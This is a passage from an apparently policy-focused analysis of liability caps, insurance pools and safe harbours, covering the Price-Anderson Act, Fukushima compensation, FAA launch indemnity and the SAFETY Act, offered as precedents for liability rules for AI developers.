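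The number of members matters even more at the start. Ten reactors paying $158 million each would provide only $1.6 billion, and a pool of five AI developers would need $3 billion from each to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion. The US government covered the gap until there were enough reactors. It did eventually withdraw, but this took twenty-five years and depended on dozens of new plants opening.

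Government indemnity, a promise to pay claims above the insured amount, still covers small reactors and the Department of Energy's contractors. The contractors' liability is limited to $16.6 billion per accident in the United States, all of which the government would ultimately pay.

Congress renewed the Act in 2024, before the authority to cover new reactors was due to expire at the end of 2025. Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) confirms that the new expiry date is 31 December 2065. Existing reactors did not need the renewal because they keep their cover for as long as they operate. The same legislation raised the cover for Department of Energy contractors from $500 million to $2 billion for accidents abroad, and widened the definition of a nuclear incident by dropping some requirements about the material involved. The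 retrospective premium and the structure of the pool did not change.

### Limits in other countries

European limits are much lower than the American total. The 2004 protocol to the Paris Convention, in force since January 2022, requires countries to make operators liable for at least €700 million per accident. The revised Brussels Convention adds public money for countries that have joined it. The country where the plant stands covers any difference between the operator's share and €1.2 billion, and the member countries jointly provide another €300 million. The total, €1.5 billion, is roughly a tenth of what the American layers could provide.

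Although ten times as much money is available in the United States, an American company with a single reactor would contribute $500 million of insurance and up to $166 million in retrospective premiums after an accident at its reactor, slightly less than the European minimum. The rest of the American money comes from the operators of the many other reactors in the pool.

The worldwide Convention on Supplementary Compensation adds only about $57 million for an American accident, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress decided in 2007 that nuclear suppliers, rather than operators or taxpayers, would pay for the United States' own contributions under the convention. In 2025 the Department of Energy was still developing the formula for charging them.

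Some countries set no limit on an operator's liability but still require it to have a certain amount of money available. German law requires financial security of up to €2.5 billion for a plant, although Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023. Japan requires 120 billion yen, around $0.8 billion. Beyond those sums, victims depend on whatever the operator owns, which may be little more than the damaged plant. The amount of financial security can therefore matter more to victims of a very large accident than whether the law caps liability.

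### Estimating the damage from a rocket launch

Under treaties of 1967 and 1972, a country is liable for damage that its space launches do to other countries, even when a private company launches the rocket. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) gives the US government's liability under these treaties as part of the reason that Congress began requiring launch companies to carry insurance in 1988. The policy must protect the government as well as the company, its customers and all their contractors.

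The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, decides how much insurance each one needs by calculating the *maximum probable loss*, the largest loss that it can reasonably expect from the launch. Under Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a loss to outsiders counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least one in ten million. For losses to government property and personnel involved in the launch, the threshold is one in 100,000.

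Suppose the FAA finds three ways in which a launch might injure outsiders or damage their property:

| Accident | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage hits a warehouse | 1 in 100,000 | $20 million |
| Wreckage hits a small town | 1 in 5 million | $80 million |
| Wreckage hits a refinery | 1 in 50 million | $2 billion |

The maximum probable loss is $80 million. The refinery accident would be far worse, but it is too unlikely to count. The company therefore buys $80 million of liability insurance. It also needs separate cover for damage to government property at the launch site.

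The launch company must insure a sum based on risk, but never more than $500 million for outsiders' claims or $100 million for government property. It can insure less if the world market does not offer that much at a reasonable cost.

The regulations also try to ensure that the insurer pays claims. It must pay from the first dollar of loss, unless the company has set aside money for the deductible. It must still pay if the company goes bankrupt or fails to pay its premium, and one party's breach of the policy does not remove cover from the others. For an orbital launch, the policy must last at least thirty days after the engines ignite. These terms are worth copying, because even a policy with a high limit does not provide much security if the insurer can easily cancel or dispute it.

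### What the government adds above the insurance

If claims exceed the required insurance, the government may pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. Consumer prices have risen about 2.7-fold since then, so that cap is now roughly $4 billion. In the refinery example, the insurer would pay the first $80 million and the government could pay the remaining $1.92 billion.

It could also pay from the first dollar when a claim arrives after the insurance period has ended, or when the policy excludes a risk that nobody will insure at a reasonable price. The rule on excluded risks may become important for launches that carry nuclear power systems. *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield, 2025) examines the insurance and indemnity problems of these launches.

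But the government's promise is weaker than an insurance policy. The company must notify the FAA promptly, the FAA must approve any settlement that the government will fund, and the President must send Congress a compensation plan. Congress must then approve the plan, and the government can pay only as much as legislation provides. Victims of a serious launch accident would need a vote in Congress before the government paid them anything, even if their claims fell within the layer the law already describes. The government also will not pay for a party's own wilful misconduct.

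The law is less generous to the company above the government's layer. The usual reading is that the company, or whoever else is legally liable, remains responsible for the rest. Launch companies thus have a large indemnity but no cap like the one that protects reactor operators. (The regulations do mention claims for which a licensee "has no liability", but in provisions about what it owes the United States, not what it owes an injured person.)

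The $500 million insurance ceiling, unlike the government's layer, does not rise with inflation. For a launch whose maximum probable loss is above the ceiling, the company's share of the risk falls in real terms every year and the government's share grows. A drafter who indexes only one layer therefore shifts risk from one party to the other over time.

Congress has usually renewed the indemnity for only a few years at a time. Resources for the Future's *Space Launch Risk Redux* describes a period when it tended to do so annually. When Congress was extending the indemnity for five years in 2004, an industry representative told Satellite News that the launch business "would probably wither" without some sharing of risk (*Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years*, 2004). The industry has an interest in saying so. The representative also pointed out that no American commercial launch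 had ever failed catastrophically, which is consistent with the indemnity being either cheap or unnecessary.

The authority was due to lapse in September 2025, but SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that the annual defence bill would extend it. Under the U.S. Code, it now covers launches for which the FAA receives a complete licence application by 30 September 2028. It does not cover the permits that the FAA issues for some reusable suborbital rockets.

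### Waiving claims among the participants

The parties to a launch also limit their liability to one another. The licence requires the launch company, its customers and the contractors on both sides to sign cross-waivers, giving up their claims against one another. Each party bears its own property damage and takes responsibility for injuries to its own employees, regardless of who was at fault. The government also signs when it is involved in the launch, but it generally gives up claims for damage to its property only above the insured amount.

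Suppose a faulty engine part destroys a rocket carrying a $300 million satellite. The satellite's owner cannot sue the launch company or the part maker, and has to rely on its own insurance. If an engineer working for the satellite's owner is injured and sues the launch company, the owner has to cover that claim. The waivers do not bind a family whose house the wreckage hits, so the family can still sue whichever company was responsible.

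Cross-waivers reserve the liability insurance for outsiders. Without them, a failed launch could produce a dozen lawsuits among companies that all knew the rocket might explode, and a claim for the $300 million satellite could use up money meant for people on the ground. Companies can usually insure their own property more cheaply than they can predict what a court would make them pay for someone else's.

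Like nuclear channelling, the waivers give a parts maker less reason to test its parts. The regulations exclude wilful misconduct from the waivers, but not carelessness, even gross carelessness.

People on board must also waive claims. A paying passenger gives up the right to sue both the launch company and the government for injuries, again except for wilful misconduct. Congress has extended the waiver between passengers and the company to September 2028, as an amendment note in the U.S. Code confirms, but the FAA's regulations still give September 2025 as the end date unless Congress changes it. A waiver between two aerospace companies, which can negotiate and insure, is easier to defend than one signed by a passenger who may understand very little about the rocket.

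### Choosing between the two methods

The nuclear method arrives at $15.5 billion without an estimate of the probability of an accident. It relies mostly on financial information, such as how much cover insurers will sell, how many companies can join a pool, and how large a sudden bill each could survive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports to Congress periodically, and says its 2021 report had to examine the condition of the industry, the state of knowledge about nuclear safety and the availability of private insurance. The report also considered the burden that higher retrospective premiums would create.

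That is a considerable advantage for a new technology, but the resulting sum may be badly wrong. A large reactor beside a city and one in a desert both carry $500 million of insurance. The sum can also reflect a wish to help the industry grow. A special rule treats a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors as having one when setting retrospective premiums, so it would owe up to $166 million instead of almost $1 billion. This may be justified, since smaller reactors may cause smaller accidents, but the rule is based on the reactors' size and number, not on an estimate of the damage they could do.

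The launch method needs engineering data because the FAA has to estimate how often the rocket will fail, where the wreckage would land, and who and what would be there. The company supplies much of this information and must keep it accurate and complete. The FAA then has ninety days to calculate the maximum probable loss, and can revise it if it receives new information before the launch is over. This work lets the FAA set an amount that fits the activity. A small rocket flying over the ocean needs less insurance than a large one flying near a city, and a company that chooses a safer route may save money.

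Nobody can check a probability of one in ten million against experience. The FAA licensed about 676 launches and re-entries between 1989 and 2023, including a record 113 in 2023. At that rate, an event with a one-in-ten-million chance per launch would happen about once every 88,000 years. The FAA therefore has to calculate the figure from probabilities that are easier to estimate. For instance, if one launch in a hundred fails, and wreckage from a failure has a one-in-100,000 chance of hitting a particular town, the chance that a launch will drop wreckage on that town is one in ten million.

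A mistake in either part can change the answer greatly. In the earlier example, the refinery did not count because its probability was only one in 50 million. If the rocket is really ten times more likely to fail than the FAA thought, that probability becomes one in 5 million and the maximum probable loss rises from $80 million to $2 billion. The company would then have to buy $500 million of insurance, the most the law allows the FAA to demand. Such a mistake is most likely with a new rocket, because it has no launch record from which to estimate failures.

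The threshold also excludes the accidents for which a legislature might most want money set aside. This is tolerable for launches because the government's layer is available above the insurance if Congress approves it, and because wreckage can do only limited damage. It would be less tolerable for an activity whose rare accidents account for most of the expected harm. In the example, the refinery contributes $40 to the expected loss from each launch and the town $16, yet the insurance requirement depends on the town.

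The NRC's rule for small reactors is a compromise between the two methods. A reactor with an electrical capacity below 100 megawatts does not join the industry pool. Its required insurance is $185 per kilowatt of maximum heat output, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the number of people living nearby. A reactor with a heat output of 250,000 kilowatts needs about $46 million of cover in an empty area. Near a city the formula gives $92.5 million, but the rule caps the requirement at $74 million. The government then covers claims above the insurance until the total reaches $560 million, the limit Congress chose in 1957.

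Heat output and population are crude substitutes for an estimate of the damage, but they are easy to measure and hard for an operator to dispute. Under the formula, operators also need more insurance where an accident could do more harm. The formula needs no accident record, although choosing the $185 sensibly requires some idea of how much damage a reactor could do.

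## How nuclear liability schemes have worked after accidents

Reactor accidents that harm the public are rare, so there is little evidence about how these schemes work in practice. The American scheme has faced one major accident at a power plant, Three Mile Island, which did little damage outside the site. After the much larger accident at Fukushima, the money arranged beforehand under Japan's scheme covered less than 2% of the compensation.

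### Three Mile Island: quick payments and slow lawsuits

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurers had $140 million of cover available. Their representatives reached Harrisburg, the nearest city, the next day, opened an office on 31 March and advertised in local newspapers, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a background paper from the American Nuclear Society, a professional body that supports the law. The governor had recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area, and the insurers advanced living expenses to people who left.

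The office paid almost $12,000 on its first day and $167,286 on 9 April, its busiest. In all, 3,170 claimants received about $1.2 million for evacuation costs, an average of about $380, and 636 people received just over $92,000 for lost wages, an average of about $145. The sums were small, but families needed the money within days, and no court could have awarded it that quickly. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the insurers asked families to return any unspent money, and families returned several thousand dollars.

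Businesses that had lost trade waited longer, because the insurers at first recognised only evacuation claims. A class action settled in September 1981 for $25 million. Businesses and individuals within 25 miles of the plant received $20 million for economic losses, and the other $5 million went to setting up a public health fund. *Three Mile Island Litigation*, an account by Berger Montague, the law firm that led the case, confirms the total.

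The injury claims took more than two decades to resolve. The insurers settled 19 cases for $3.3 million in February 1985, including $1,095,000 for a five-year-old boy, and had already settled about 250 other claims, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island settlements total $3.3 million*. In 1995 a federal appeals court ruled that the remaining plaintiffs could seek punitive damages, and that the operator's insurance and the industry pool could pay them (Public Utilities Fortnightly's *TMI Plaintiffs Can Seek Damages* (1995)). After a large accident, such a ruling could let some claimants' punitive awards use up money that others needed for compensation. The ruling made no difference here because a lower court dismissed the claims of 1,990 plaintiffs without a trial, and in December 2002 the appeals court refused to hear their appeal. Their lawyers then gave up, as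 the Associated Press' *For Three Mile Island plaintiffs, legal action is over, lawyers say* reported.

These dismissals are hard to judge. The American Nuclear Society holds that nobody substantiated any harm to health from the accident. If there was none, paying nothing was the right result. But someone whose cancer was caused by the accident would have had the same difficulty proving it.

The insurers paid about $71 million altogether, and the industry pool paid nothing. By 1997 the insurers had spent $42 million on settlements and $28 million on expenses, so about 60% of the money reached claimants. That is only slightly better than the half that Ball cites for ordinary tort litigation. The accident accounts for nearly half of the $151 million that the nuclear insurance pools paid in the Act's first 43 years. The American scheme has therefore handled small claims decently but has never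 been tested by large ones.

### Fukushima: unlimited liability and the state's money

Japanese law made nuclear operators liable without limit, even if they were not at fault, but required them to arrange only 120 billion yen of financial security per plant. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

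TEPCO received 188.9 billion yen under its indemnity contract with the government. Most of the rest came from a body that the state created after the accident, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation. In an August 2026 notice, TEPCO (2026) put the corporation's grants so far at 11,552.4 billion yen. Together with the indemnity, that comes to just over 11.7 trillion yen, or about $78 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. TEPCO was applying for the 172nd time, because it expected its compensation payments by the end of September to exceed everything it had received. An automated summary of the company's January 2026 plan, on Japan IR's *Tokyo Electric Power Company Holdings, Incorporated* (2026), gives an expected final figure of 13.67 trillion yen, which needs checking against the plan itself.

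Companies and sole proprietors received more of this money than individuals did. TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) shows that by April 2025 individuals had received about 3.5 trillion yen, plus 0.4 trillion yen for losses from voluntary evacuation, while companies and sole proprietors had received 7.4 trillion yen. The figures also include decontamination costs. A scheme that covered only injury and property damage would cost much less than Japan's, but would leave many businesses and local authorities to bear their own losses.

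TEPCO's liability was unlimited, but without the grants it could have paid no more than it owned. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators make yearly contributions to the state body. This is a little like the American retrospective premium, except that Japan had to design the arrangement after the accident and the state advanced the money.

Liability without fault has still helped claimants. In September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 of the 221 people in one evacuation lawsuit, and held the company responsible whether or not it had been negligent (Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026)). The court did not hold the government responsible, because the accident might have happened even if regulators had used their powers. In 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned an order that four former TEPCO executives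 pay 13 trillion yen in damages, finding that they could not reasonably have predicted such a large tsunami.

The Fukushima accident shows that a country without a cap on liability can still need a way to finance the operator. We can't tell from one accident whether unlimited liability made TEPCO more careful than a cap would have.

### What the American cap is worth to an operator

The cap on liability subsidises an operator by saving it the cost of insuring against damage above the cap. Economists usually measure this subsidy as the extra annual premium an operator would have to pay for full cover.

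*Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) gave the first detailed estimate. *Capping Environmental Liability* (Heyes and Liston-Heyes) corrected it and also applied the method to Canada. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) took a different approach. The figures below use prices from different years.

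| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million before the 1980s reforms, about $21 million after | Insurance premiums and an official worst case |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $13.3 million before, $2.3 million after | The same, with the insurance terms corrected |
| Congressional Budget Office | About $0.6 million | Engineering models of accidents |

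Dubin and Rothwell set out to estimate the probability of accidents of every size, although hardly any had happened. They started with two figures. The first was an expected insurance payout of $280,000 per reactor each year, which they inferred from the premium for the operator's private insurance, then $160 million of cover, after deducting the insurers' costs. The second was an NRC estimate that an accident causing at least $10 billion of damage had a probability of eight in ten million per reactor per year.

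Let *q* be the damage a reactor does to outsiders in a year, in millions of dollars. In most years it is zero. With the insurance terms stated correctly, the two facts are:

*E*[min(*q*, 160)] = 0.28

*P*(*q* ≥ 10,000) = 0.0000008

The first line is the insurers' expected payout, since they pay for damage only up to $160 million. Dubin and Rothwell then fitted a log-logistic curve to both facts. This type of curve allows for rare but enormous losses. For a liability cap *C*, the expected damage above the cap is *E*[max(*q* − *C*, 0)], and adding an allowance for insurers' costs gives the subsidy.

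Insurers would pay the first $160 million of damage from a larger accident, but Dubin and Rothwell assumed they would pay nothing if the total exceeded that amount. The same premium therefore has to cover part of every larger accident too, which implies that accidents are less common than Dubin and Rothwell thought. Correcting this mistake cut the estimates by a factor of four to ten.

Even the corrected figure of $2.3 million looks too high. The NRC estimated that a reactor would have an accident causing $10 billion or more in damage once in 1.25 million years. The cap was then about $7 billion, and accidents between $7 billion and $10 billion add very little to the expected loss. For the subsidy to be $2.3 million a year, the average accident above $10 billion would have to cause about $2 trillion in damage, even after allowing 30% for insurers' costs. Either the curve gives heavy weight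 to losses far beyond the official worst case, or the calculation contains another mistake.

The Canadian subsidy estimates depend heavily on how much damage the worst accident is assumed to cause. Heyes and Liston-Heyes assumed a one-in-a-million yearly chance of such an accident and tried several figures for its damage. When they raised the damage from C$1 billion to C$100 billion, the estimated subsidy rose from C$0.67 million per reactor to C$164 million. They found that expert estimates covered that whole range, though most were in the lower half.

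Instead of using premiums, the Congressional Budget Office took the probability of fatal accidents from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and the number of injuries and the property damage from a government model of a release at Limerick, near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. It estimated a subsidy of about $600,000 per reactor, which it thought was less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Even a subsidy ten times larger would add about 1% to that cost. But the office wrote that a $500 billion accident would happen three times in 100 million years, which implies an expected cost of $15,000 a year, and it did not explain the difference. It warned against treating its $600,000 figure as precise.

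Older official estimates vary just as much. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, cites a 1975 government estimate of $317,000 to $403,000 per reactor in 2001 prices, and a later one of $3.05 billion a year for the whole industry in 1991 prices. About 110 reactors were running at the time of the later estimate, so it comes to nearly $28 million per reactor a year.

A more basic weakness of using premiums is that it assumes insurers know the risk. The insurers told the NRC's contractors that they do not. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft of the NRC's report to Congress, explains that underwriters rely mostly on judgment because they have so little experience of losses. Fukushima did not change their premiums or reserves, although one company left the insurance pool. In the magazine *Regulation*, Heyes (2002) called both his own estimate and Dubin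 and Rothwell's unreliable at best, and described the problem as "symmetric ignorance", in which neither the insurers nor anyone else knows the odds.

The estimates also do not show how much the cap influences investment. They assume that insurers would sell unlimited cover at a price close to the expected loss. Insurers might charge many times more, or refuse, so a cap with a small expected cost could still determine whether a company builds a plant. But the cap may be worth much less than estimated to a judgment-proof company, which would not buy full cover unless the law required it.

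### Whether insurers and other operators made plants safer

An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has reason to prevent one. American Nuclear Insurers, the group that sells the operators' liability cover, sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and makes recommendations to the operators. It considers a reactor's type, size, location, containment and operating history when setting premiums.

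The premium is probably too small to change operators' behaviour much. It averages $1.5 million per site, and even doubling it would cost an owner far less than a long shutdown. Insurers also refund part of the premiums when claims are low, but the refunds depend on the whole industry's losses, so a careful operator shares the reward with careless ones.

Insurance on the plant itself puts stronger pressure on operators. After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that an owner might be unable to afford to clean up its site, and it now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for each site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the nuclear utilities, currently provides it. NEIL's members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after the accident to inspect plants and spread good practice. An operator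 that refused to cooperate with INPO could therefore put at risk the insurance it needs to keep operating.

The utilities have financial reasons to watch one another. They own NEIL, so they share its losses, and in 2019 NEIL carried 27.1% of the risk on each of their liability policies. If damage from an accident at one utility's plant exceeds its policy limit, they all owe retrospective premiums. They also depend on public trust, and a meltdown at one plant could turn voters against all of them.

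Trout cites an example of INPO using its influence from Joseph Rees's 1996 book *Hostages of Each Other*. One utility's managers had ignored INPO's warnings, so INPO took the unusual step of sharing the warnings with the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs. INPO normally keeps its criticism within the industry, which makes operators more willing to be frank with it but makes it harder for the public to tell whether INPO is doing its job.

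There is less evidence that this made plants safer. Trout reports that commentators have found INPO very effective, and Rees's study is the main support for that view. A detailed case study can show that inspectors changed how a company behaved, but not how many accidents they prevented. In a later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout, who now works for an AI insurance company, acknowledges that scholars disagree about how often insurance reduces harm overall. They have also found insurers underpricing risks to win customers and encouraging box-ticking.

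INPO's effect is especially difficult to separate from the NRC's. Both changed how they oversaw plants after Three Mile Island, and both cover every American power reactor, so there are no plants overseen by only one of them to compare. INPO's success against the two executives does not isolate its effect either, because the NRC had also received the warnings, and Trout lists the constant threat of regulation among the conditions that made self-policing work. Reliable plants also earn more money, so owners had a reason to maintain them properly even without outside pressure.

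Unlike INPO, the NRC can order a plant to close. Its fines have been small, but a shutdown is expensive. After a near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in the early 2000s, the NRC fined the owner only a few million dollars, whereas replacement power and repairs reportedly cost hundreds of millions. The case also reflects badly on both the NRC and the industry, because a serious problem developed despite their inspections.

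INPO probably helped, given its access to plants and influence over managers. But nobody has measured how much, and it has always had a strong regulator behind it.

No one has measured how much the liability cap reduces care, either. When the City of Toronto and others unsuccessfully challenged Canada's C$75 million cap in court, the economist Ralph Winter testified that the cap must make accidents more likely, but that he could not say whether the increase was 13% or 35%. An internal memo from the operator, Ontario Hydro, supported part of his argument by showing that the company weighed the cost of safety measures and had some discretion over them even under regulation. In 1997 the company stopped production at seven reactors after a report called safety there only "minimally acceptable". But poor management could have caused those safety problems under any liability law.

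### The argument over the largest losses

Critics object that the liability cap favours nuclear power over competitors such as solar and wind, which gain nothing from it. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to help a new industry, and Legal Planet's *Risk, Subsidies, and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) complains that Congress never repealed this help after the industry matured.

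Other energy sources also have unpaid costs. Heyes and Liston-Heyes put the subsidy to nuclear power at well under 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in most of their Canadian scenarios, and they cite a 1992 study that estimated the environmental harm from existing coal plants with scrubbers at 3.5 cents. This is a reasonable defence of the subsidy where nuclear power competes with coal, but a weak one where it competes with a cleaner source.

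The critics' other complaint is about who pays after a catastrophe. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Nuclear Report Summary Fact Sheet* (2021) cites an estimate that a fire in a pool of spent fuel could cause 143,000 cancer deaths and $599 billion of property damage. The current American limit of $16.3 billion would cover less than 3% of the property damage alone. Earth Track, which campaigns against energy subsidies, calculates that liabilities in Japan are more than fifteen times the American maximum. That calculation appears to include cleaning up the plant, which the Price-Anderson Act does not cover, but Fukushima's compensation payments alone are nearly five times the American maximum.

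Earth Track also points out that the industry pool is worth less than its face value because the owners pay in instalments. At 5% interest, $15 billion paid over seven years would be worth about $12.6 billion at the time of the accident. Victims bear any losses above the limit unless Congress decides that taxpayers should cover them.

Defenders reply that victims would do worse without the Act. The American Nuclear Society argues that people with a right to sue might still be unable to collect. Under ordinary bankruptcy law, a company's secured lenders take the assets pledged to them, and everyone else shares what is left. The first people to win in court might collect in full before the company fails, leaving nothing for someone who develops cancer ten years later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended in 2021 that Congress keep the Act with only modest changes, because it gives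 victims a prompt and fair way to resolve claims.

Suppose an accident does $40 billion of damage. The operator has $500 million of insurance and $12 billion of other assets. It owes $4 billion to secured lenders and $4 billion to ordinary bondholders.

| Rule | Victims receive |
|---|---|
| Ordinary bankruptcy, with no industry pool | About $7.8 billion |
| The Price-Anderson Act | $16.3 billion |
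| The same industry pool, but no cap on the operator | About $23 billion |

In the first case, the secured lenders take $4 billion and the victims share the remaining $8 billion with the bondholders, in proportion to what each is owed. The victims get about $7.3 billion from this, as well as the insurance money. Under the Act they get more than twice as much. For a company whose only asset was the ruined reactor, the difference would be greater still, since bankruptcy might leave the victims with little more than the insurance. (They could do better than this if they also had a good claim against a wealthy supplier.)

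The defenders are right that most victims would be worse off if Congress simply repealed the Act. But the third row shows that victims benefit from the pool, not the cap. A law could make every reactor owner contribute to the pool and still let victims claim against the assets of the operator that had the accident.

The defenders' remaining argument is that companies would not build reactors on those terms. A vice-president of New Brunswick Power said in 1994 that Canada's liability cap had been a prerequisite for building the Point Lepreau plant, and US Vice President Dick Cheney warned that nobody would invest in nuclear power if Congress let the Price-Anderson Act lapse. Heyes replied that this might be true but did not justify renewal, because someone would still have to show that the plants were worth building. If the government wants to help the industry, he would prefer cash subsidies,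 which would not weaken companies' incentive to be careful. However, a company without enough assets to pay for the damage from an accident would still have too little incentive to prevent one.

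## Setting the conditions for protection and checking that they are met

Nuclear operators get the same liability cap whether they are careful or careless. If a legislature wants protection to reward care, it has to decide what a company must do to qualify and who checks that the company has done it.

### Three ways to earn protection

Under the most demanding approach, officials examine a particular product and approve it before it causes any harm. American law protects anti-terrorism technologies and some medical devices this way. The review is slow and expensive, but at least it covers the product that may later cause harm.

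A cheaper approach is to name a technical standard and protect companies that follow it, without inspecting them in advance. If someone sues, the company tries to prove that it was following the standard when the harm happened. Several states do this for companies that suffer data breaches.

The easiest approach to administer is to protect companies that publish certain documents, as the RISE Act would have done for AI developers. Federal securities law has had a rule like this since 1995. When a listed company's profit forecast turns out wrong, investors generally cannot recover their losses from the company if it labelled the statement as a forecast and published "meaningful cautionary statements" alongside it. A court then has to judge the warnings, but not how carefully the company made the forecast.

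Without a safe harbour, compliance with a safety regulation is evidence of reasonable care in most states, but a jury can still decide that a careful company would have done more. A *regulatory compliance defence* gives compliance more weight, and can defeat the claim. Under Texas's moderate version, courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk. The claimant can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented important information when the government was setting it.

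### Applying for protection under the SAFETY Act

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies worried about selling security products to civilian customers. The maker of a bomb detector might earn a few thousand dollars from a sale but face ruinous claims if the detector missed a bomb. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits the liability of companies whose anti-terrorism technologies the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has approved.

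"Technology" has a very broad meaning here. The Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies* lists stadium security programmes, the security system at One World Trade Center, a mail-screening service and software for finding weak points in a building's defences.

Suppose a company has developed a scanner that detects explosives in bags. It applies to the Department of Homeland Security with technical data, test results and details of its insurance, and certifies that the facts are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The department's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) give officials thirty days to check that the application is complete and another ninety to decide. They can take a further forty-five without giving a reason. Preparing an application can take much longer. The president of one security company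 told SecurityInfoWatch's *Tech Trends* that certification had taken two years.

DHS considers whether:

- the scanner works and is ready to use
- the company's potential liability is extraordinarily large or hard to quantify
- the company would probably not deploy the scanner without protection
- the public would face a serious risk without it.

None of these criteria is compulsory, so DHS can protect a product that the company would have sold anyway. Under Grey's test, a legislature would have to establish that lawsuits seriously threatened the industry before it granted any immunity. If DHS rejects a company's application, the company cannot appeal.

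DHS also decides how much liability insurance the company must carry, and that amount becomes the company's liability cap. DHS can consider the company's existing cover, what similar companies buy and the losses from past mass-casualty events. It cannot require more insurance than the world market offers, or so much that the cost would "unreasonably distort" the product's price. As with nuclear plants, the cap therefore depends partly on what insurers will sell, and may be far below the damage an attack could do.

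The insurance requirement has a serious weakness, because a company that lets its policy lapse keeps the liability cap for everything it has already sold. DHS can end the approval, but that affects only later sales. Victims could still claim against the company's own assets up to the cap, but the company might not have enough to pay them. A drafter would do better to copy the rules for space launches, where the insurer has to pay even if the company has missed a premium.

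### Designation and certification

The Act has two main levels of protection. For *designation*, a company generally has to show that its technology has worked in operational tests or earlier use. The company then gets the liability cap, and claimants have to sue in federal court. They cannot recover punitive damages, and their awards fall by any insurance payments or government benefits they can claim for the same loss. For example, a widow who loses $1 million and receives $400,000 from a life insurer can recover at most $600,000.

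Designation also channels liability to the company that sells the technology. On DHS's reading of the Act, if a scanner misses a bomb at a stadium, victims can sue only the seller over the scanner's failure, not the stadium or the seller's suppliers. This is like the rule in the Paris Convention, except that the seller is not strictly liable. Victims still have to prove their case under rules drawn from state law.

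*Certification* gives the seller more protection. The seller must supply safety and hazard analyses, and DHS must review the design and conclude that the technology will perform as intended, match the seller's specifications and be safe to use. In return, courts presume that the seller has the government contractor defence. The Supreme Court recognised this defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) for manufacturers that build military equipment to government-approved designs. The SAFETY Act extends it to sellers that designed their own product and sold it to private customers.

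A claimant can rebut this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the seller deliberately deceived DHS during the application. Rebuttable presumptions are usually the weakest form of safe harbour, but this one is close to full immunity, because no evidence about the scanner itself can rebut it.

Suppose a design flaw in a stadium's scanner lets a bomber through, and the explosion causes $400 million of losses. The government declares the attack an act of terrorism. The scanner's seller has the $50 million of insurance that DHS requires and $150 million of other assets.

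| | No protection | Designation | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can victims sue the seller over the design? | Yes | Yes, in federal court | Only if it deliberately deceived DHS |
| Most the seller could pay | $200 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Can victims sue the stadium over the scanner's failure? | Yes | No, on DHS's reading | No, on DHS's reading |

The last column shows what looks like a drafting mistake. A seller loses the government contractor defence if victims prove that it deceived DHS, but the regulations do not expressly remove its liability cap. A seller that obtained its approval by fraud might therefore owe no more than an honest seller with only a designation.

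Certified sellers must still carry insurance, although victims of a design flaw will rarely be able to claim on it. The insurance is probably more useful when an individual scanner leaves the factory with a faulty part, because the government contractor defence traditionally covers designs the government approved, not failures to follow them.

DHS can also give a temporary designation to a technology that still needs testing in the field. The designation normally lasts no more than three years, and DHS can restrict how the seller uses the technology or end the protection at any time. This is the Act's closest equivalent to a cautious licence for a product that is not yet well understood.

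### A popular law that courts have hardly tested

DHS approved only six technologies in the programme's first sixteen months, then sixty-eight more by mid-2006 after it improved the process. Jones, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Luncheon With Special Guests From DHS*, count more than 1,400 approved applications since 2004. In the slides, a DHS official also credits the programme with raising security standards at sports arenas. That is plausible, since arenas must document their security to win approval, but DHS is judging its own programme and offers no comparison with arenas that did not apply.

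The number of approvals shows that companies want the protection, but it doesn't show whether the protection would hold up in court. Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015) noted that no court had yet tested the protection. The first attempt to use it came after the Las Vegas shooting of October 2017, when a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel fired on a music festival and killed 58 people, by the count at the time.

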